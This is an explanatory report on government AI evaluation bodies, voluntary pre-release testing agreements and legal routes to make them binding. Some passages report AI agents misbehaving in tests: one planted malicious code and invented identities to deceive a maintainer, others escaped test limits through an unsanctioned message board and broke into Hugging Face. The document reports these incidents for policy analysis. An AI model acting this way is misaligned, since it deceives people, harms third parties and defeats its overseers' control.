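# Statutory independence for government AI evaluation bodies, and how voluntary testing agreements could be made binding

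## Government AI evaluators and the meaning of statutory independence

A government AI evaluator is a public body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and reports its findings to the developer and the government. Britain and the United States each set one up in 2023, and the European Union followed in 2024. The British and American bodies depend mostly on voluntary agreements. Under these agreements, frontier developers (companies that build the most capable general-purpose models) let the government examine models before release, but developers can stop doing so without legal penalty.

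Proposals to put government AI testing on a legal footing tend to mix two ideas. One is to require developers to submit to testing. The other is statutory independence, which means protecting the testing body by law so that neither ministers nor the companies it examines can distort its findings. A legislature could adopt either idea without the other.

### What a pre-deployment test involves

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body examines a model before the developer releases it. The developer usually gives the evaluators remote access to a near-final version, which stays on the company's computers.

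The evaluators then measure what the model can do in areas where its help, or its own actions, could cause serious harm. The British AI Security Institute's listed research areas include cyber attacks, influence over people's views, and a model's ability to conduct AI research or copy itself without human help. In a cyber test, for example, evaluators might have the model attack a practice network and record how far in it gets.

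The evaluators then attack the safeguards, which are the developer's refusals, filters and monitoring. They write requests meant to get past them and record how much work this takes. The two measurements should be read together, because a dangerous ability is less worrying if the safeguards around it hold for weeks than if they fail in an afternoon. Finally, the evaluators report to their own government and to the developer, which may fix what they found.

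British and American evaluators have no legal power to demand a model or forbid a release. In October 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." His remarks accompany the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In the same speech he promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but no British evaluator could have enforced his request at the time.

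Testing also has a scientific limit. A model that fails at a dangerous task may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have had too little time or the wrong tools to draw it out. Test results are evidence for a decision about release, and under voluntary testing the developer normally makes that decision.

### The three bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had operated since April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the international summit at Bletchley Park. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. In February 2025 the technology secretary, who did not need Parliament's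 consent, renamed the institute and restated its remit around security, covering chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle (2025) announced this to Parliament in a written statement on 24 February, ten days after the closing date in the official record of the *AI Safety Institute*.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until the Prime Minister broke up that department in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) divided DSIT's functions and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. AISI's official government page confirms the move. AISI still appears on its own website as "a directorate" of DSIT, which is out of date about the department, but "directorate" remains a fair description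 of its legal position. AISI is a group of civil servants inside a department, and no act of Parliament establishes it. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a smaller body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name in June 2025, according to MeriTalk. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though its published assessments still use the older initials. Its role rests on an executive decision by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who designated it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing frontier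 AI, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. It had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee unanimously advanced a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. That is about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to a November Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The story calls CAISI "an independent division" of the Commerce Department, which overstates its independence, since it is an office two levels down inside the department. Its position there has also become less clear. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. In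 November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The EU AI Office has the firmest legal basis of the three but is the least separate from its parent body. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set it up inside its directorate-general for digital policy by a decision of January 2024, and reported in 2025 that it had more than 125 staff. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines the office as a function of the Commission. The act makes the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models, which it does through the office. Since August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to evaluate a model without the developer's agreement and to impose fines.

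### Evaluator, standard-setter, auditor, regulator

These bodies differ in what they can do, although people often call them all "regulators" or "watchdogs". Suppose a new model can break into a poorly defended company network.

An evaluator establishes that a model can break into computer networks, and how reliably it does so. A standard-setter writes the agreed method for running such a test, or sets the level of ability at which extra precautions become good practice. An auditor checks whether a company has kept to an existing standard, such as its own published safety policy. The British government's planned support for "AI verification" is a form of auditing, since the Cabinet Office describes it as checking claims about how developers have built and tested their systems. A regulator can make the company delay the model, restrict it, or pay a penalty for having released it.

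One body may hold several of these roles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American car-safety regulator, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets binding national standards. CAISI evaluates and also works on standards, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* limits that work to guidelines and voluntary standards. AISI is mainly an evaluator and a research laboratory.

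The American government can restrict an AI model with little involvement from its own evaluator. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI, the department's testing office, had only a peripheral part in the decision, and attributes the outcome to a contest among people with influence over the president.

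### Four questions that define independence

A statutory body gets its existence, duties and powers from an act of the legislature, so a minister cannot abolish or redirect it alone. That permanence is valuable, but it does not make the body independent. NIST, for example, exists by act of Congress, yet the Commerce Secretary still directs it. Whether a body has statutory independence depends on what the law provides on four points.

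**Who appoints and dismisses its leaders?** In April 2026 the administration fired CAISI's new director within days of his appointment. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. No law prevented any of this. AISI's leadership has been more stable, but it has overlapped with the Prime Minister's staff. Its director, Henry de Zoete, is a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records that Leung was both the Prime Minister's AI adviser and AISI's chief technology officer until the end of September 2026. This may well have made AISI more effective, but it also meant that the person advising the Prime Minister on AI policy helped to run the body whose findings might reflect badly on that policy.

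A minister who controls an evaluator's budget can punish it for an unwelcome report without mentioning the report. Funding from the tested companies carries the opposite risk, capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. The law can reduce both risks, for example by fixing a levy that companies must pay whatever the evaluator finds. AISI refers to "long-term resourcing commitments", but the next government can drop a commitment made to one of the government's own directorates. Congress funds CAISI one year at a time.

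Kyle's statement is an ordinary example of ministerial direction. He told AISI's team what its work covered, and that it did not cover freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. In the US, Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* notes that CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary. NIST also gives CAISI the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is reasonable for a trade official but awkward for a body that also measures the dangers of those technologies.

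Control over publication probably matters most for a body that has no other power, since publication is then its only means of putting pressure on anyone. CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. ABC News reports that critics fear the administration could alter or mute CAISI's findings in deference to the industry. In Britain, AISI wrote to the Prime Minister on 29 November 2026, and the Prime Minister's Office published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). That counts in the government's favour, but AISI has no statutory right to publish over a minister's objection, so this kind of openness lasts only as long as ministers want it to.

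### The ladder of legal forms

In Britain, the least independent type of government body is a unit of a department, such as AISI, which has no legal existence apart from the minister. Next is the executive agency, which is still part of a department but has its own chief executive and a published document setting out its budget and tasks. Even a body with fairly little independence can exercise strong powers. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, an executive agency, licenses drugs, although the licensing powers legally belong to health ministers.

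Above that is the arm's-length body in the stricter sense, which has its own board and legal personality. (Officials also use the term for executive agencies.) At the top is the statutory regulator, such as the Financial Conduct Authority, which gets its powers over firms directly from acts of Parliament and its funding from fees those firms must pay. The Treasury still appoints its chair and chief executive, so ministers have some role at every level.

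Governments choose these forms for many reasons, and danger to the public is not always a main one. In the reorganisation that brought AISI into the Cabinet Office, the Prime Minister also created a OneGov Delivery Agency to run services including staff pensions and the Government Car Service "at arm's length". The car service therefore got more formal distance from ministers than frontier AI testing did.

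The United States has fewer levels of independence for government bodies. An office within an agency, such as CAISI, has a structure set by the officials above it, who can rename or reorganise it. An agency such as the car-safety regulator has duties that Congress wrote into law, but it belongs to a department, and the president can dismiss its head at will. An independent commission is outside the departments. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members on staggered five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. Its statute allows the president to remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, a restriction known as for-cause removal. How much this protects commissioners depends on how the Supreme Court interprets the president's power to dismiss officials.

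### A duty on developers is a separate matter

Greater statutory independence changes an evaluation body's relationship to its government, but does not by itself compel an unwilling developer to hand over its model.

In the EU, a developer that refuses the Commission access to a general-purpose model risks a fine. The AI Office can conduct the evaluation, but it is not independent because it is part of the Commission. The Commission also promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. If it wanted to soften a finding for the sake of a trade deal, the office would have no separate legal standing to resist.

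Britain's Climate Change Committee, by contrast, can speak independently of ministers but has no power over companies. Parliament created it through the Climate Change Act 2008 to advise on emissions targets and report each year on progress. Ministers appoint its members, fund it and may give it directions, but the act expressly bars them from directing the content of its advice or reports. The committee routinely criticises governments in public. No company has to show it records or follow its recommendations. An AI evaluator set up this way could publish a damning report on a model even if ministers objected, but only if the developer had agreed to let it examine the model.

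## What the voluntary testing agreements promise and where they fall short

Since November 2023, developers and governments have announced several voluntary arrangements for outside testing of frontier models. These arrangements differ in how much access they promise and whether their terms are public.

### From Bletchley to the "morally binding" accord

The first promises came at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where a group of governments and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. A week earlier, Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, had argued that developers should not be "marking their own homework". The British government, which chaired the session, published a summary that did not specify which models the companies would supply or how early. The following April,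 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given AISI anything close to pre-release access, though the others had never agreed to a date for providing it.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The full text is public, so outsiders can check whether companies comply, and several signatories missed the deadline for publishing a framework.

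The Seoul text is weaker on government access. Companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" by independent evaluators, their home governments or other bodies those governments approve of. An American developer could therefore deny AISI access to all its models and still comply with the text.

The commitments also don't make anyone responsible for deciding whether companies have kept them. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the accompanying safety information only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping them.

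In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement with CAISI (then the US AI Safety Institute). These were the first firm promises to give an American government body access to AI models. NIST announced that the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after release, but it did not publish the agreements. Both companies supplied models, and later that year the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published the results.

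By 2026 CAISI had renegotiated those two agreements and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The British government has published memoranda of understanding from 2025 with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but these are statements of shared aims, not contracts. The public knows less about the testing itself. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3 and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan, the minister, answered that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models under test, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So a developer that stops cooperating with AISI may not even damage its reputation unless somebody leaks the fact.

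In an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump asked companies to submit models voluntarily 30 days before release, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the signed order, Fortune (2026) reported.

The order left the details to a framework, which officials showed to selected companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it, so what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models, whose inner workings the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. That gap is odd because a developer can't recall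 an open model after release, so testing has to happen before then to be in time.

The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", according to a person familiar with the briefing quoted by Fortune (2026). Smaller developers complained that a few dominant firms were shaping the rules in private conversations. Groups from the left and the right jointly asked the White House to release the text, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework covers a given model or whether a company has complied with it.

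The best-known promise is the accord Trump signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that it contains four voluntary steps. Among them, each company is to set up "robust internal controls", work with an independent external auditor who assesses them, and form a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump posted the text online the same day, so unlike the summer framework, it is public.

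The accord is more about corporate governance than testing. None of the steps that Rugaber and colleagues list would give a government body access to a model, and the auditors' findings go to the company's own directors. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also reports his plan for a board of about ten people to oversee it. The signatories acknowledged that it might "over time" make sense to turn the steps into law, but opponents in the Senate blocked a bill at around the same time. Amodei said the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

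The president decides what consequences a company faces for breaking a morally binding promise, and they could be serious. The Commerce Department had already put export controls on two of Anthropic's models in 2026, so an American developer has strong reasons to stay on good terms with the federal government even where no law requires it to submit to a test. The British government has much less leverage over the same companies.

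### Models withheld from AISI in September 2026

The difference became visible within weeks of the August meeting. At the start of September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for sensitive cybersecurity and biology research, and offered it only to selected American organisations. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let AISI test it first. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) states that this was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report in the Commons with the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). The Cabinet Office said only that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic.

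On 24 September Politico reported a likely explanation. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg and that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to reports collected in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), AISI would not get to test the new models either.

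A senior American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the handling of the previous model, Mythos 5. As Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, AISI tested that model even though the American government had reviewed it and Anthropic had restricted it to selected American organisations. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) also reported the change, but included no explanation from the White House or the companies.

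Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic broke a promise, because the detailed terms of its arrangement with AISI are not public, and the Seoul text defers to home governments anyway. Either way, an informal request from another government was enough to interrupt Britain's testing for about six weeks, and Britain could do nothing except complain. AISI could still examine the models later, but a late test misses the period when a developer can change the safeguards before anyone uses the model, which is most of the reason for testing before release.

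### What the developer decides during a test

Even when a model does arrive, the developer has made several choices that affect what the evaluators can find.

One issue is which version of a model gets tested. According to Fortune, American officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than copies saved partway through training. The instruction is sensible, since results from a half-trained model may not apply to the finished one. However, if tests find problems in a finished model, the company can adjust its filters and monitoring before launch, and probably little else. Anthropic's earlier cooperation went further. In September 2025 the company said it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, configurations it does not offer to the public, and internal security information.

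Which version an evaluator tests also matters because developers sell the same model with different restrictions. Mythos 5.1 shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5.1, which is generally available but blocks some of the work that Mythos allows vetted researchers to do. An evaluator with access only to Fable could try to bypass the blocks, but would learn much less about what the model can do without them.

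Voluntary agreements can also leave evaluators little time. The 30 days in the American framework are a maximum, so a company that hands over a model for only a week still complies. In 2026, METR, a private non-profit that assesses frontier models, had ten business days before the release of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 to examine how good the model is at AI research (METR 2026). It ran a small number of its own tests, but based its assessment primarily on material Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR disclosed this and called the result preliminary.

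A third choice concerns safeguards. To measure what a model can do, evaluators need a copy that does not refuse dangerous requests, and only the developer can provide one. AISI's cyber tests of Mythos 5, reported in summer 2026, ran with the developer's cyber safeguards off and with internet access. Ticong reports 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. In one run, an agent (a model working through a task on its own) tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI added that its set-up did not reflect commercial use.

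This episode supports both sides of the argument about voluntary testing. AISI found something important because Anthropic had trusted it with an unrestricted model. But AISI also let an agent act on an outsider's software project, which gave Anthropic a legitimate reason to be more careful about granting such access. Anthropic acknowledged failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour, and paused some external cyber evaluations while it tightened containment. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer may pause testing for a good reason or because the last results were embarrassing, and outsiders will struggle to tell which reason applies.

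The follow-up was less satisfactory because AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic reported severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with the new model, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5, but cautioned that the test does not predict behaviour in the real world. AISI had caught Mythos 5 misbehaving, so it was well placed to check the reported improvement.

### Risks that arise before release

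Most of these promises take effect when a company prepares to release a model, but a model can do damage before then. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got round the limits on the test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. No customer misuse was involved, and an evaluator who waited for the release candidate would have been too late to prevent the break-in.

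The incident also showed that the agreements settle little about disclosure. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The Seoul text, the fullest of the published promises, sets no deadline for telling a government that an agent has escaped a test. In the United States, Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Straits Times read this as a possible shift away from the president's repeated dismissal of binding requirements.

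Routine use inside the company raises the same difficulty over a longer period. In a letter to the Prime Minister of 29 November, AISI warned that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that this appears to be speeding up development. A model might spend months writing code and running experiments before the company offers it to anyone. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the group assess the risk of agents inside their companies going out of control. METR reported that, apart from cases it marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. So outsiders can examine internal use without a law requiring it, but this was a one-month pilot with four willing companies, and any other company could decline to take part without giving a reason.

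### Who may publish the findings

Governments decide what AISI and CAISI publish, while developers usually have a say in what private evaluators publish. METR's work with Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows several versions of this arrangement.

For the Mythos 5.1 summary in September, METR wrote a draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under stricter terms that let Anthropic redact any part of the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR made minor changes after comments from the company but kept all its conclusions. The right to veto did no visible harm here, but if Anthropic had used it, the public would not have seen the review.

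By then Anthropic had promised "wide-ranging access" to METR, which had investigated the incidents at OpenAI. The first major results came out on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research and development. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was withholding confidential details that might help rival developers move faster.

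METR did have some protection. It could state its main conclusions about risk freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It could also disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

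Readers therefore have the verdict and a description of what is missing, but not most of the evidence. The missing evidence matters more than it would for a simple pass or fail because, according to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might interpret it differently, but they can't see it.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business and trade committee, raised these redactions with the Prime Minister at a hearing on 30 November. He said Anthropic had "redacted a lot of the evidence published by an evaluator" about how it uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). If he meant METR's November assessment, he was right about the amount but imprecise about the subject, which was the acceleration of research rather than the use of AI for safety. The public knew about the redactions only because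 METR had secured the right to mention them.

Anthropic's reason deserves some weight too, because details of how to speed up AI research are commercially valuable and publishing them could spread the risk that METR was measuring. A statutory evaluator would have to keep some of the same secrets, but under the voluntary arrangement the company decides which details are secret.

Burnham responded by describing his talks with the leading developers, including Anthropic, some of whom had told him that intervention was needed. He had just set out four principles for AI, including independent verification by experts "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Embedding would help with access, but without a right to publish, the experts could see the evidence more closely than METR did and be no freer to describe it.

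### The case for keeping testing voluntary

The best argument for the voluntary system is that government testers have found real faults and developers have fixed them. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could have combined them with a further trick to take over the computer session the agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI also sent the company more than a dozen reports of ways around its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic, too, changed its defences in response to what government testers found. None of this required statutory powers, and a formal enforcement process might well have been slower.

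Voluntary testing also started quickly. The British and American institutes were publishing joint results about a year after Bletchley. The EU legislated instead, and its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August 2026. If Britain and the United States had waited for legislation, they would have missed the chance to test several generations of models, and their evaluators would have started with legal powers but little experience.

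Less obviously, trust can also give evaluators access that a law might not. A legislature has to describe in advance what companies must hand over. In 2023 few people would have thought to require "early versions of the safeguards, and the data behind the classifiers" (filters that detect dangerous requests), yet Anthropic gave government researchers both. Many supporters of voluntary testing fear that compulsion would end such cooperation. Good relations also help with recruitment. Jade Leung came to AISI from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, whom the institute hired in 2024 to lead its research, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People like them know what to ask for, and their former colleagues may be more willing to answer.

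Ministers have given their own reasons. Sunak asked in October 2023 how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Narayan's promise to legislate "wherever necessary" leaves those who want a law to show that it is needed. Burnham told Byrne's hearing that he wanted AI to remain "a force for good", with large gains for health research and productivity. He presented his principles as the start of an international conversation that Britain would lead through its G20 presidency. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the US vice president has praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

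Sunak's argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Three years of testing have taught governments a fair amount about what to ask for: an unrestricted version of the model, enough time to test it, information about how the developer uses it internally, and the freedom to report findings. Testing methods will keep changing as models do, but that is a better reason to leave technical detail out of a statute than to leave out the duty to hand over the model.

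The other benefits depend on the developer wanting to take part and its home government allowing it to. OpenAI's one-day repair shows how well the system works when both conditions are met. In September 2026, Anthropic's home government did not allow it to take part, and AISI did not get the model despite its technical skill and good relations with the company.

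## Legal routes for making a developer's promise enforceable

Suppose a developer promises to give a government evaluator 30 days with its next model before release, but releases it after five. Under the existing voluntary agreements, the evaluator can do little more than complain. Six main routes can turn such a promise into a legal duty, and the EU uses a hybrid that draws on more than one of them. The routes differ in who can take the developer to court, what a judge can order, and how easily the developer can avoid the duty.

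This section describes the six main routes, roughly from weakest to strongest, and then the hybrid. Under the weaker routes, a duty is enforceable only if the developer has written it or at least agreed to it. Emergency powers and a direct statute don't need the developer's consent.

### A contract with the evaluator

A promise becomes a contract if both sides intend it to be legally binding, the terms are definite enough for a judge to apply, and each side gives something in exchange. The current documents mostly fail the intention requirement. Britain's memoranda with developers are not contracts, and NIST also described its 2024 agreements as memoranda of understanding.

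Even a binding research agreement seldom gives a court grounds to order a developer to hand over a model. Such agreements typically commit the parties to reasonable efforts and let either leave at short notice. The usual remedy for a breach is damages, but an evaluator sells nothing and loses little money when a model is released early. A judge can order a party to keep its promise where damages are inadequate, but English judges avoid orders that would force two parties to keep working together under court supervision. In 1997 the House of Lords refused to make the supermarket company Argyll keep a shop open, although its lease required it to. Testing a model takes far more cooperation than keeping a shop open, since the developer's engineers have to supply an unrestricted copy, keep the connection running and answer questions.

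A promise not to do something is easier to enforce than a promise to do it. In 1852 an English court would not order the opera singer Johanna Wagner to perform at Benjamin Lumley's theatre, but it did forbid her to sing elsewhere during the term of her contract. An evaluator could similarly have the developer promise not to release the model until 30 days after the evaluator's access begins. The contract could also set a sum the developer must pay for early release. English courts will enforce such a term if it protects a legitimate interest and the sum is not out of all proportion to that interest.

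The government, not AISI, would be the party to the contract and would decide whether to sue. If the contract included a no-release clause and a tip-off came on day four, the government could ask for an emergency injunction. By day six the model would have customers, and a judge would hesitate to take it away from them. But the developer could avoid this most simply by refusing the clause. The evaluator offers free expertise and some goodwill, which may not be enough to persuade the developer to accept a veto over the launch date.

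### Deception law

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A developer's public statements are subject to this law, but only the FTC can sue under it.

Privacy policies are the best precedent for enforcing a voluntary promise. American law did not generally require websites to publish them, but the FTC took action against companies that published policies and then broke them. Facebook settled such a case in 2011 and agreed to independent privacy assessments every two years for 20 years. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating that settlement. So a first case tends to produce an order about future conduct, possibly with outside audits, and a heavy penalty follows only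 if the company breaks the order.

Promises about testing fit this law less well. A promise made privately to an evaluator misleads no consumer, and someone choosing a chatbot may not care how long a government office examined it. A company also doesn't necessarily deceive anyone by changing its plans. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices addresses part of this problem by treating a company's failure to keep a commitment in a code of conduct as misleading if the company has advertised that the code binds it and the commitment is firm and checkable. Even then, the failure has to be likely to affect what consumers buy.

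In the 30-day example, the FTC's case depends largely on what the developer told its customers. If its website still advertised a 30-day government test on the day of release, the FTC would have a reasonable case. If the model's documentation described a completed 30-day test, the case would be strong, because that is a false statement about the past. The developer can avoid a case by writing that it "aims to" provide access or by saying nothing, so deception law has the awkward effect of putting the companies that promise the most at the greatest legal risk.

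American states have similar laws, and California is now using one against a frontier developer. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes no testing agreement. Bonta instead alleges that OpenAI misled the public with general assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but it had publicly disclosed 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

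Bonta wants binding orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, restitution, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. He also alleges public nuisance, a claim that treats the unsafe testing itself as a danger to the community, so he does not have to prove a broken promise. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

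The case also shows how a general law enforcer gathers evidence. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a formal demand for information at the end of September. Bonta complained that by the time he sued, his subpoenas had produced only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that account is right, a subpoena is a poor substitute for testing, because it yields only documents, which arrive slowly while the company argues over each one.

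### A duty to publish a safety framework and follow it

California and New York have gone further by requiring developers to make promises. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it close to the Californian law.

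Both laws require the largest developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how they assess and control catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. The main terms below come from the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

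| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations, including later fine-tuning | Same |
| Developers with the full duties | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year, with affiliates | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer knows or reasonably believes it happened |
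| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for that penalty | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |

The framework has to cover ten topics, including the use of outside evaluators and the risks of using models inside the company. But SB 53 only requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" them. The law sets no minimum amount of testing, and a developer could probably comply by writing that it brings in outsiders when it thinks that would be useful. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the logic as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. The law does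 much more to trust companies than to let government check them, since California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, has no right under SB 53 to test a model.

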